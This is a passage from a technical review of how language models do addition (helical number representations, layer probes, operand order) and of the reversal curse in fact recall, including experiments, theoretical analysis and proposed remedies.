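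### Adding by turning a dial

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each number's representation combines positions on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, with a part that grows steadily as the number increases. They call this structure a generalized helix because a line and a circle together make a helix.

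On a circle with period T, the number a is at the angle 360° × a/T. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, like turning a clock hand. On the circle with period 10, 27 is at 252° and 45 is at 180°. Their sum is 432°, or one full turn plus 72°, which is the position of the digit 2. On the circle with period 100, 97.2° and 162° add up to 259.2°, the position of 72. The steadily growing part distinguishes 72 from 172, which has the same position on all four circles.

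To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the right number into the network using only its position on the helix. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the full original activity and 3.09 when they used a polynomial description with the same number of terms. The helix therefore carries most of the information about the first number that the model uses to add.

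The evidence for how the model combines two helices is weaker. The natural candidate is the identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

which gives the same result if x and y change places. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation in the network, and they allow that their "Clock" algorithm may be one method among several.

Even if GPT-J uses a helix to represent the sum of a and b, the steps before it can depend on their order. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring both numbers to the last position, and MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum. The researchers described the input to each important neuron as a combination of waves in a, in b and in a + b, each with its own strength and offset. Swapping the numbers does not change the waves in a + b, but it changes the others unless the neuron treats both numbers identically. The neurons depended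 mainly on a and b in layers 14 to 18, and mainly on a + b from layer 19 on. Order could therefore affect the early calculation and stop mattering later.

The main analysis doesn't compare the model's answers to a + b and b + a, but the data would allow it. The 10,000 sums include 4,950 pairs that differ only in order. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, so if its errors were independent, it would get exactly one sum right in about 1,550 of those pairs. A much lower count, after accounting for differences in difficulty, would be a reason to look for a shared step.

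The trigonometric and heuristic accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, and both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. If a wave in the first number repeats every five numbers and peaks at 2, it is highest whenever that number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. A neuron that becomes active near the peak fits the label "the first number leaves 2 when divided by 5", so both teams could be describing the same neuron. They disagree about whether the waves are the main mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues argue that features of this kind are only part of a more complex mechanism.

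### Four stages across the layers

Of these studies, only *Addition in Four Movements* looked directly for operand order. It trained linear probes on each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to find where different kinds of information become readable at the end of the prompt. The structure of the sum becomes readable first, followed by carries and the sum itself between about layers 14 and 19. The separate digits of the result become readable in later layers, and the probes identify them with high accuracy after about layer 28. The paper also applied the model's final scoring step to each layer's activity to see when the answer emerges. In 1,000 sums with three-digit numbers, the right answer became the top-ranked one between layers 23 and 31.

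One of the structure probes classified sums by whether the first number was larger than, smaller than or equal to the second. After training on two-digit numbers, it was nearly 100% accurate on four-digit ones by layer 14, so the network has information about which number is larger just before carries become readable. The probe's accuracy then declines gradually, as one might expect if later layers used this information less, though the model may not use it at all.

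If this account is right, swapping the numbers should change only the first stage, because the carries and the digits of the sum are the same in both orders. A single probe read the carries in a given column almost perfectly by layer 19. If its test sums included both orders, as a random selection would, the model represents carries in much the same way whichever number comes first. The study also tested its probes on operations they weren't trained on. A probe trained to read the hundreds digit in additions was right more than 80% of the time on multiplications at its best layer, and 60–70% on subtractions. The equivalent check for operand order would be to train a probe on sums with the larger number first and test it on the rest.

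### Why order effects don't identify the mechanism

Whether a model answers equivalent questions alike does not reliably show whether it uses heuristics or an algorithm. A collection of heuristics can produce the same scores when the operands a and b are swapped, even if none of its neurons is symmetric. This happens if each neuron with activity f(a, b) is paired with another with activity f(b, a) that raises the same answers by the same amounts. Swapping the operands then exchanges the two neurons' activities and leaves every answer's score unchanged.

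A compact algorithm can receive a misread number, as in the earlier example of a column method that goes wrong only when 45 comes second. This could happen in Llama3-8B, where separate attention heads deliver the first and second operands. Such a fault could also explain the thousands of pairs that Yan and colleagues' models got right in only one order, although those models wrote out their steps, which adds other places for errors.

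Researchers could test whether a model uses the same neurons for 27 + 45 and 45 + 27 by switching off the neurons the first sum depends on and then asking for the second. This could be more informative than counting wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues have a method for identifying the neurons a particular prompt should need, and their code is public. Neurons that respond to the result should stay on, because both sums have the same result. If the model then failed on 45 + 27 as often as on 27 + 45, the two orders would share even the neurons that respond to operands. If it still answered 45 + 27 correctly, it would have separate neurons for each order at that stage, though later stages could still be shared.

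### Work from 2026

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes the literature as still divided between heuristics and more structured mechanisms, such as separate pathways for each digit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) starts from the heuristic neurons and examines them across symbols, word problems and computer code, a much larger change of form than a swap.

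*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* questions whether the circuits found so far are what the model really relies on, or only an incidental part of the computation. Carries are an essential part of addition, and there is strong evidence that even frontier models have difficulty with them. The doubt applies most to long sums. Adding two two-digit numbers involves at most one carry into the tens and one into the hundreds, and a model that reads each number as one token may not handle carries as a separate step.

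The mechanism may also differ between models. Bolton and colleagues found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit was usually odd if the right one was odd, and even if it was even. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68–70%, and no more common than chance in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B. A circle with period 2 would explain the pattern in Qwen, because it represents only whether a number is odd or even. The pattern's absence in Llama and Gemma might mean that they work differently, or only that they made too many errors of every kind, since both got less than 30% of the products right.

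Bolton and colleagues describe an explanation of addition by Wen and colleagues (2026) that has clear consequences for commutative pairs. In this explanation, the network represents the carry into a column as a continuous quantity and rounds it down. In 27 + 45, the units add up to 12, so the quantity for the tens column is 1.2 and the carry is 1. In 27 + 43, the units add up to 10 and the quantity is exactly 1.0, so any downward noise turns the carry into 0 and gives an answer of 60 instead of 70. Wen and colleagues found that errors in ten-digit sums were concentrated near such boundaries and that digits were often off by one.

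The digits in each column add up to the same total in either order, so a model of this kind is as likely to get 43 + 27 wrong as 27 + 43. It would tend to fail on the same pairs in both orders, often with the same wrong answer, even if the noise in the two calculations were independent. Matching errors near a carry boundary are therefore weaker evidence of a shared procedure than matching errors in a sum such as 27 + 45.

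## Facts learned in one direction: the reversal curse

A question about a stored fact gives the model only half of the fact, whereas a sum gives it both numbers. Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model that has learned a fact from one half to the other can also recall it in reverse. They ran two experiments with invented training texts and one with real celebrities.

### Invented people

For the main experiment, the researchers randomly paired names and descriptions generated by GPT-4 to create facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The training set had 30 facts with the name first, 30 with the description first, and 30 that appeared in both orders in separate texts. Each fact came in 30 wordings per order, which made 3,600 short texts. The researchers included the facts in both orders to show the model that such statements can be reversed.

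Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes, then tested them on the one-way facts at temperature zero, using wordings that were not in the training texts. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers from the largest model, which has 175 billion weights.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 |
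| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description word for word, which is harder than giving a name.

Exact marking would miss an increase in the right name's probability that was too small to make it the model's first choice. The researchers therefore gave the models descriptions from the name-first facts and compared the probability of the right name with that of a random one. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one, or about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000. None of the 12 runs showed a statistically significant difference. With only 30 facts per run, a small increase could have gone undetected, but in 11 of the 12 runs the right name was slightly less probable on average than the random one.

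More training text did not help. When the smallest GPT-3 model was trained on 40,000 texts, it got 99.9% of the description-first facts right in the trained order and none in reverse. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on two Llama and two GLM models, using the same invented people. After training on next-token prediction, they got 59–72% of the name-first facts right in the trained order and 0% in reverse.

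In another experiment, Berglund and colleagues used instructions instead of facts about people. They trained some Llama models on 1,100 instructions of the form "Answer [question] with [answer]", and others on the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the instructions, the training set also included the question followed by its answer. On the remaining 100, the models answered correctly more than 80% of the time if the instruction put the question first, and less than 7% of the time if it put the answer first. They think even the few correct answers in the answer-first case were probably luck.

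A learner that reversed every "A is B" sentence would make many mistakes, because such sentences often only place A in a class, as "Marie Curie was a physicist" does. One could therefore object that the models are right not to reverse these sentences. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the experiment with invented people, because each description fits one person and a third of the facts appeared in both orders. People may rely on knowing what a director is to reverse such a sentence, but GPT-3 models also know enough about directors to do it, since they reverse the same sentences almost perfectly when the sentences are in the prompt.

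Berglund and colleagues suggest that a model could have inferred the reverse fact and still not produce it, because language models learn to predict what people would write. The probability test is evidence against this only if the inference would have raised the probability the model gives to the right name.

### Real celebrities

To see whether the curse affects real knowledge, the researchers took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb, a film database, and asked GPT-4 for their mothers and fathers. It named the parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent, and it named the celebrity 33% of the time.

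The 79% is a share of all the parents, while the 33% is a share of only the pairs in which GPT-4 had already named the parent. GPT-4 got both questions right in about 520 pairs and only the parent question right in about 1,050. It was not asked about the children of the parents it could not name, so the other two cells of the two-by-two table are empty and Yule's Q cannot be calculated. The results show that GPT-4 can know the parent without knowing the child, but not whether knowing the parent makes knowing the child more likely.

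Keeping only the pairs with a correct first answer also favours the parent question, but this cannot explain the whole drop. If the two questions had been equally hard, GPT-4 should have answered the second correctly for about 79% of the remaining pairs, or more if success on the two is positively correlated.

Two things could have biased the 33%. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about private individuals, which would lower the figure. This is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap, because Llama-1 models without any such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Shared surnames could raise the figure, since a model that knows only Craig Hemsworth's name could still guess that he is Chris Hemsworth's father.

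The frequency objection is more serious and has two versions. The first is that texts more often name the star before the mother than the other way round. Berglund and colleagues suspect this too, but it doesn't count against the reversal curse. If the model could use one stored fact in either direction, the order in which texts state the fact would not matter.

In the second version, the difficulty is recognizing the name. "Tom Cruise" appears constantly in training texts and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" rarely, so a model may barely recognize her name and never retrieve the record, even if the record works in both directions. The celebrity test cannot rule this out, but the experiment with invented people can, because each name appeared exactly as often as its description. After training on description-first facts, GPT-3 could produce the name "Uriah Hawthorne" but could not use it to recall what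 he had composed.

A model can learn a fact in its rarer direction if that direction is still common enough in the training text. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) reports 54,800 Google results for "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia", about 42 times as many as the 1,290 for "Indonesia's capital is Jakarta". Two early models, BERT and RoBERTa, still gave accurate and consistent answers about capitals, most likely because many of these facts appear word for word in their training texts.

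These results come from models from 2023 or earlier. A brief search found no repeat of the celebrity test on newer models, and *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a 2026 survey, still illustrates the curse with GPT-4's old answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Fine-tuning tests have continued. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) trained a model on questions such as "The husband of Alice is?" for 100 randomly paired couples, then asked it to name each husband's wife. Accuracy stayed at zero unless the training data included extra examples designed to fix the problem. A second test with parents and children gave the same result.

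Anyone who repeats the celebrity test on a current model should turn off written reasoning. A model that can write before answering could list famous people who might be Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son and recall each one's mother. It would then be using the forward question to answer the reverse one.

### The same facts in the prompt

The failure disappears when the fact is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 models three solved examples, then a fact about an invented person and a question in the reverse order. Models of all four sizes scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.7% in one. The test was easy because the model only had to copy the answer from just above the question.

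Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, made a fairer comparison with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on Berglund and colleagues' texts or put the whole training set into the prompt. They then gave it a description from the name-first facts and compared the probabilities it assigned to four names, so it could not write out any reasoning first. The question did not list the names as options. The model was right almost every time with the texts in the prompt, even though it had to pick one person out of the whole set, and almost never right after fine-tuning.

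Guessing among four names would give 25% accuracy, so the fine-tuned model did far worse than chance. Lampinen and colleagues explain that it always chose names that had come at the end of training texts. Names from the name-first facts never appeared there, so the model always chose names from the description-first facts instead. An accuracy of zero therefore reflects a strong bias toward those names as well as missing knowledge, and it would hide a weak association between the description and the right name. This makes Berglund and colleagues' probability test more important than their exact-match scores, although the same bias may have affected that test if some of the random names came from the description-first facts.

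Lampinen and colleagues also used comparisons between invented things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". The first is correct whatever the words mean, so the objection about validity doesn't apply to this test. As before, putting the facts in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin. The invented words may have made the long prompt harder to use.

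Fine-tuning did produce some reversal when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues took 110 real categories of animals and objects, replaced the words with invented ones, and wrote 2,200 short articles about them. After training on these, the model did better than chance on reversed facts, though worse than when the articles were in its prompt. The researchers suggest that the other facts gave the model an indirect way to connect the terms. A model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" may link eagles to birds through the wings, without having reversed the first sentence.

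Small models can fail even when the fact is in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) gave models a sentence such as "The son of Michael is John" and then tested the relation in reverse. Small models trained for the study, including a version of GPT-2, had trouble preferring the right name to a wrong one, but the larger Mistral model did not. GPT-3's near-perfect scores may also be partly due to the three solved examples. The contrast between prompt and weights therefore holds for models above a certain size, and nearly every chat system in use is far above that size.

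### When the model can choose from a list

A question in the reverse order can also be multiple-choice. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models on the one-way facts about invented people, then asked open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. The table shows the results for two of the models, in per cent. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions. For open questions, the score is the share of the words in the right answer that appear in the reply, so common words can add a few points.

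| Model and order in training | Open: name given | Open: description given | Multiple choice: name given | Multiple choice: description given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, name first | 92.3 | 0.3 | 65.3 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, description first | 6.5 | 93.6 | 28.2 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, description first | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |

After name-first training, the models could rarely name the director of "A Journey Through Time", but they usually picked Daphne Barrington from a list. After description-first training, Llama 2 could name the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" when given no options, but did little better than guessing when choosing from four names. The other four models showed the same pattern, as did two models with 70 billion parameters.

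Lin and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to start recall from names. Given a description and four names, the model recalls what it knows about each name and looks for a match. This works if it learned the facts with the name first. If the description came first, the model recalls nothing useful from the names, and it doesn't try recalling the name from the description, even though it does this for open questions.

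To test the explanation, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. Even when the question gave a description and the model had learned the facts with the description first, 71–89% of the recalled facts began with a name. Llama 2 13B, for example, wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies" and chose him, although its training texts had named Uriah Hawthorne as the composer. When asked about real celebrities, the original chat models began with a name 91–100% of the time. What a model writes about its reasoning may differ from what it does, as with Claude's account of adding 36 and 59, so they also measured how strongly the attention paid to each part of the question influenced the answer. In the middle and later layers, attention to names had more influence than attention to descriptions.

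Names and descriptions occurred together equally often in both kinds of training text, but only name-first training helped. A simpler explanation, that the models pick the name they have most often seen near the description, would also have to explain why order matters.

### The order of the names or the meaning of the relation

In the Tom Cruise example, the reverse question starts from the other person and also uses "son" instead of "mother". Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*. They trained small models from scratch on texts about invented groups of people. For most groups, the texts stated each relation from both sides, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but for 500 test groups, the texts stated each relation from one side only.

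Suppose a model has read only "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" uses the converse relation but keeps the names in the trained order, with A given and B as the answer. The best models got more than 95% of such questions right. The question "Who is the father of B?" uses the trained relation but reverses the order of the names, and accuracy on such questions peaked at around 50%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models understand the converse relation well enough and fail at reversal mainly because of the order in which they learned the names.

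The 50% is far above the near-zero scores in the fine-tuning experiments. Zhu and colleagues' models may have managed a partial reversal because they had seen thousands of facts in both orders and had practised answering questions in the reverse order about other people. Berglund and colleagues' training set contained only 30 facts in both orders. Zhu and colleagues did not test the effect of order in large pretrained models, so it is unclear how far the 50% applies to them.

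Wording can matter as much as order in other kinds of model. *DiffER* (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA, a masked diffusion model, on facts about parents and their children. In the table, A is the child and B is the parent. The rows show the form in which the model learned the facts, the columns show the form of the test question, and the cells show accuracy in per cent.

| Form in training | Test asks for A's parent | Test asks whose child A is | Test asks whose parent B is | Test asks for B's child |
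|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A's parent is whom?" | 92 | 24 | 25 | 47 |
| "A is whose child?" | 6 | 83 | 13 | 0.3 |
| "B is whose parent?" | 10 | 14 | 83 | 20 |
| "B's child is whom?" | 48 | 1 | 12 | 95 |

After LLaDA had learned who A's parent is, it answered the reversed question, "Who is B's child?", correctly 47% of the time. It answered "Whose child is A?" correctly only 24% of the time, even though that question starts from the same person as the training question and has the same answer. Rewording the question lowered accuracy more than reversing it did. LLaDA does not write from left to right, so this result is weak evidence about GPT-4, but it shows why a reversal test needs a control for rewording. Berglund and colleagues had one, because their questions in the trained order also used new wordings.

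### One record with a one-way index, or two records

Models trained on facts that give the name first cannot produce the name from a description, but they can usually pick it from four options. A printed telephone directory sorted by name works similarly. Finding the number for a name is quick, but finding the name for a number means reading every entry. With a shortlist of four names, a reader can simply look up each one. Lin and colleagues' results fit well with the idea that models, like the directory, store each fact once and index it only by name.

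In the rival picture, a model stores a fact as two separate records, one for each direction, and one-way training writes only the forward record. The multiple-choice results fit this picture too, since the model could find the right name by using the forward record to check each option. In both pictures, one-way training leaves one record that the model can reach from only one side. The pictures differ on facts learned in both directions, which the model may store either as one record with two indexes or as two records.

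To decide between them, a researcher would teach a model a fact in both orders, change it in one order and then ask in the other, as in the transfer test described earlier. Berglund and colleagues cite work by Meng and colleagues, who edited facts inside a model and found that the edits did not carry over to the reverse direction. This suggests that the model stores the two orders separately, but an edit might also add an exception for one order and leave a shared record unchanged.

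In Zhu and colleagues' results, models seem to index facts by person much more than by relation. A model trained on text that calls A the father of B can use what it stored under A to answer a question about A's son. Two questions that start from A may therefore draw on the same stored fact, even when a question that starts from A and one that starts from B do not.

The multiple-choice results also show that a model can give inconsistent answers while using a single record of a fact. After description-first training, Llama 2 scored 93.6% on open questions that gave a description and 26.8% when the same kind of question came with options. The failures come from the question format, which makes the model start from the name instead of the description. They cannot come from a second, faulty record, because the model had learned each fact only once.

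### Relations that hold in both directions

"Married to", "sibling of" and "shares a border with" are symmetric, so the same words describe the relation in both directions, and the reverse statement always follows. If a model fails on one of these, the cause cannot be confusion about the converse relation, and the objection about validity doesn't apply.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) describes a way to score symmetry. The model completes "Bart Simpson is a sibling of", where the expected answer is Lisa, and then "Lisa Simpson is a sibling of", where the expected answer is Bart. Maggie is also Bart's sister, so counting only the model's top answer would sometimes mark a correct answer wrong. The measure reduces this problem by looking at the model's top few answers.

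The 2020 study of BERT and RoBERTa found high accuracy and consistency for the relation "shares borders with". Here too, the most likely reason is that the training texts contained many of these facts word for word. Consistency on "is the opposite of" was much lower but still decent.

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how the fame of each name affects the answers, using spouses, siblings, neighbouring places and twin towns from the public database Wikidata. The main models were from the OLMo 2 series, whose developers publish their training texts, so the researchers could count how often each name appears in 11 terabytes of text. They asked yes-or-no questions in both orders at temperature zero, with up to 36 combinations of alternative names for each fact, and counted a fact as recognized if any combination got a "yes".

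OLMo 2 13B accepted that Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul has a sibling named Diego. When one name appeared more than 100,000 times and the other was much rarer, the models recognized the fact more often with the common name first. The order made no significant difference when both names were common.

This directly supports the frequency objection. Both questions use the same words, relation and names, yet the models do better when the famous name comes first. But He and colleagues counted names, not sentences, and texts about the Maradona family probably tend to start with Diego. The result could therefore come from how common each name is or from the order in which the names usually appear. It could also come from a tendency to answer "yes" to questions that begin with a famous name, since the score counts only "yes" answers to true statements.

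The absence of a difference between two common names is also weak evidence of a shared record. He and colleagues used McNemar's test, which compares the number of pairs that the model recognizes only in the first order (b) with the number that it recognizes only in the second (c):

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Like the accuracy gap, χ² is 0 whenever b and c are equal, however often the model contradicts itself.

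The best figures for a commercial model come from *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed about 100 million facts that another project had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The project asked the model for facts about one subject, then about the people and things named in the answers, and so on. If the model named B as A's sibling, it should also have named A as B's sibling when asked about B. It stated only 23% of sibling pairs and 16% of marriages in both directions. When Ghosh and colleagues asked about 100 of the missing marriage statements, the model supplied 9% of them.

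These rates are much lower than a database that stores each marriage once would give. However, GPT-4.1 could have left out a spouse because it listed other facts about that person instead. Also, only about 75% of the collected facts were accurate, and a marriage the model made up may not appear again when it is asked about the other partner. The follow-up question reduces the first problem but not the second. A better test would use only marriages known to be real and ask the model to name each partner's spouse.

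Neither the frequency objection nor the validity objection applies to Zhu and colleagues' experiment, because they wrote all the training texts and "A is a friend of B" implies that B is a friend of A. For the test groups, the texts stated each friendship in only one order. The models answered well when the question named A and much worse when it named B. The gap was about as large as for fathers and sons, even though friendship has the same name in both directions.

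## Why the reverse is not learned, and what the remedies store

Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" changes what a language model predicts after "Alice". To name Bob's wife, the model has to predict a name after "Bob", and the training may not improve that prediction. This is easiest to see in a model small enough to store all its facts about people in one grid of numbers.

### A weight matrix for two couples

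Suppose a model learns that Alice's husband is Bob and that Carol's husband is Dan. It has one weight for each pair of question word and possible answer name. It scores each name by adding up that name's weights for the words in the question.

In the simplest version, every weight starts at zero and training can change each one separately. Training on the example about Alice and Bob then changes only the weights that start from "Alice" and "husband", the words in its question. It raises the weight from Alice to Bob and leaves the weight from Bob to Alice at zero. Jeon and colleagues describe a 2024 proof by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues that, in a model of this kind, the probability of the forward answer approaches 1 with more training, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above chance.

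Real networks don't keep their weights separate in this way. The grid W is the product of two other matrices, so a change made for Alice can also alter the weights that start from Bob. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* analyses this case and finds that the model still doesn't learn the reverse. Many grids would answer the training questions correctly, and the analysis builds on an earlier result that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends towards the one with the smallest nuclear norm. This norm is the sum of the grid's singular values, and it is small when a few simple patterns are enough to build the grid. Formally, training solves the problem

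minimize ‖W‖∗, provided that (score of the right answer) − (score of any other name) ≥ 1 for every training question.

For the two couples, the solution is the following grid, multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions.

| Score added to | by "Alice" | by "Carol" | by "Bob" | by "Dan" | by "husband" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Carol | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Bob | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
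| Dan | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

When the question asks for Alice's husband, Bob scores 7 + 2 = 9 and the other three names score −3. The paper represents "wife" as the opposite of "husband", so its column is the "husband" column with the signs reversed. When the question asks for Bob's wife, Alice and Carol therefore each score 2, and Bob and Dan each score −2. These scores favor the two wives over the two husbands, but they don't distinguish Alice from Carol, because the columns for Bob and Dan contain only zeros.

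The paper proves that the wives tie in this way for two or more couples. The proof assumes that the model has one layer and gives both words in the question equal weight, that each name's vector has nothing in common with any other name's, and that the minimization problem has a single solution. Making "wife" the opposite of "husband" helps the model by supplying the meaning of the converse relation in advance, so the failure must come from the names. This agrees with the experiments on invented families, where small models handled converse relations well but had trouble when the names came in the other order.

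### Sentences that state nothing new

The same paper proposes a remedy called the identity bridge, which adds examples that link each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These examples contain no information about who is married to whom. The paper proves that, with these examples added, the right answer to every reverse question gets the highest score if the vector for "name" is zero, which is halfway between the vectors for "husband" and "wife".

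Four numbers for each couple show why this works.

| | "Alice" in the question | "Bob" in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for Alice over Carol | f | g |
| Preference for Bob over Dan | l | m |

The fact about Alice's husband requires l to be at least 1, and the identity examples require the same of f and m. No training example sets g, the number that the reverse question depends on, so the nuclear norm decides it. For this small table, the norm is

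√(f² + g² + l² + m² + 2|fm − gl|).

Without the identity examples, f and m are 0 and l is 1. The norm is then 1 + |g|, which is smallest when g = 0. With the identity examples, f, l and m are all 1, and for g up to 1 the norm is √(4 + (1 − g)²), which is smallest when g = 1. The rest of the grid lowers g, to about 0.44 for two couples. The model therefore scores Alice above Carol as Bob's wife, by a little under half its margin on the training questions.

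If g were 1, all four numbers would be equal, and a single pattern would link each name to the other. Weakening that pattern would weaken both directions, so the record would be shared. At g = 0.44, the two directions share only part of what the model has stored.

In the paper's tests on Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained model, the identity bridge raised accuracy on reverse questions about couples from almost zero to about 50%. The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" never worked. The successful version used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", together with "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" and "The name of Bob is Bob". These examples present "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as two subjects with the same name. The training data give the wife of "Alice's husband", and the model has to extend that fact to "Bob".

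The two versions are equivalent in the one-layer theory, so the theorem doesn't explain why only one works in Llama. The successful version also trains the model to answer "Alice" to a question about a wife, so it is closer to the reverse fact than the description "adds no new information" suggests.

The remedy is fragile too. The model quickly learned to repeat the name in the question, answering "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife, and never stopped completely. Reverse accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names and 10% for three-token names. Accuracy also depended on weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights during training and so favours simpler solutions. It was 12% at a weight decay of 0.15, 55% at 0.30 and 33% at 0.45.

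### How much one training text changes

Researchers can't solve for the weights of a large model as they can for two couples, but they can estimate how much one more training text would change a given answer. This estimate is called an influence function. If a text enters the training data with a small extra weight ε, the log-probability of the answer changes by approximately

ε · g_answerᵀ H⁻¹ g_text.

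Here g_text is the direction in which the weights must move to make the text more probable, and g_answer is the corresponding direction for the answer. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the finished weights. A text has a large influence if the two directions are similar. In the simplest version of the grid, "Alice's husband is Bob" changes weights that start from Alice, while the answer to "Who is Bob's wife?" depends on weights that start from Bob, so the text has no influence on which wife the model names.

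*Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes how Grosse and colleagues (2023) estimated which training texts most affect the probability a large language model gives B after reading A. By its account, texts in which A comes before B had far more influence than texts in which B comes before A. This extends the evidence for the reversal curse beyond fine-tuning on a few dozen invented facts. But the result is an estimate based on small changes around the finished weights, and it can't show how a model stores a fact that its training texts stated in both orders.

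### Remedies that train the model to predict the other name

A left-to-right model predicts later words from earlier ones, so it is trained to predict Alice from Bob only if some text puts Bob first. The most direct remedy is to add reversed versions of the training texts. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, note that this can work, but that it may distort the statistics of the language or require someone to write paraphrases. The reversed texts also state the reverse fact directly, so a model that then answers both questions may store one record or two, like any model trained on both statements.

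Including reversed versions of a few facts in the training texts improves accuracy on the remaining facts only slightly. *DiffER* tested a remedy on the diffusion model LLaDA that included reversed versions of 200 of the 1,513 facts about parents and children, hid whole names instead of parts of names during training, and trained the model to fill in converse relations. For facts learned as "A's parent is B", accuracy rose from 24.9% to 26.3% on "Whose parent is B?" and from 46.7% to 49.8% on "Who is B's child?"

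Masked language modelling changes the training task but not the texts. The training program hides some of the words in a sentence, and the model learns to predict them from the words on both sides. BERT was trained this way. If the sentence is "Alice's husband is Bob" and the word "Bob" is hidden, the model learns to recall Bob from Alice, as it does in left-to-right training. It also learns to recall Alice from Bob when her name is hidden, which left-to-right training on this sentence does not teach.

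Masked diffusion models learn by filling in hidden words, with anything from a few words to the whole text hidden. Jeon and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully explain why these models do better on reversed questions. Hiding A in "A is B" gives the model practice at recalling A from B, but only with the blank before B. In the test question "B is …", the blank comes after B.

Their explanation separates what the model stores from how it finds it. In a one-layer model, the word B at position j adds

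α_ij · Y_AB

to the score of A for a blank at position i. Y_AB is the stored link from B to A and doesn't depend on where the words are. The attention weight α_ij does depend on position and controls how much of the link reaches the blank. Training with the blank in front of B strengthens Y_AB, and a question with the blank after B can use the same link, provided that enough attention still goes to B.

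To test this, they trained one-layer models on sequences that contained pairs of letters in one order only. On the reverse order, the diffusion models got 34–56% right, depending on sequence length, while a left-to-right model got 0%. Reverse accuracy also depended heavily on how the network represents position. With ten tokens, it was 11.5% when position altered the stored links themselves. It was 43.1% with the method most current models use, which lets position affect only attention, and 99.8% with a simpler method that adds a fixed amount to the attention score for each step of distance. These results support the explanation for a one-layer model, but in a deep network positions affect more than this one link.

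A diffusion model uses one record, Y_AB, to recall A from B in both "… is B" and "B is …". It uses a different record, Y_BA, to recall B from A, and learns it when the program hides B. On this account, each record works in both word orders, but the model needs two of them to answer both questions about a couple.

### One record or two: testing the remedies

Coda-Forno and colleagues asked whether a model that passes a reversal test has one record for both directions or learned a second record for the reverse. They write a fact as "A > B" and its reverse as "B < A". In both, A is the source and B is the target. In most tests, they trained the models on many facts in both orders, so that the models could learn what "<" means, and withheld the reverse of the others.

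They compared two remedies, masked language modelling and an adaptation of it for decoder-only models, the left-to-right type behind most chat systems. In the adaptation, each training text contains a copy of the fact with a blank, such as "… > B", followed by the full fact, "A > B". The loss counts only the full fact, so the model still predicts one token after another, but it has to use B to predict A. The test question has no blanks and begins "B <".

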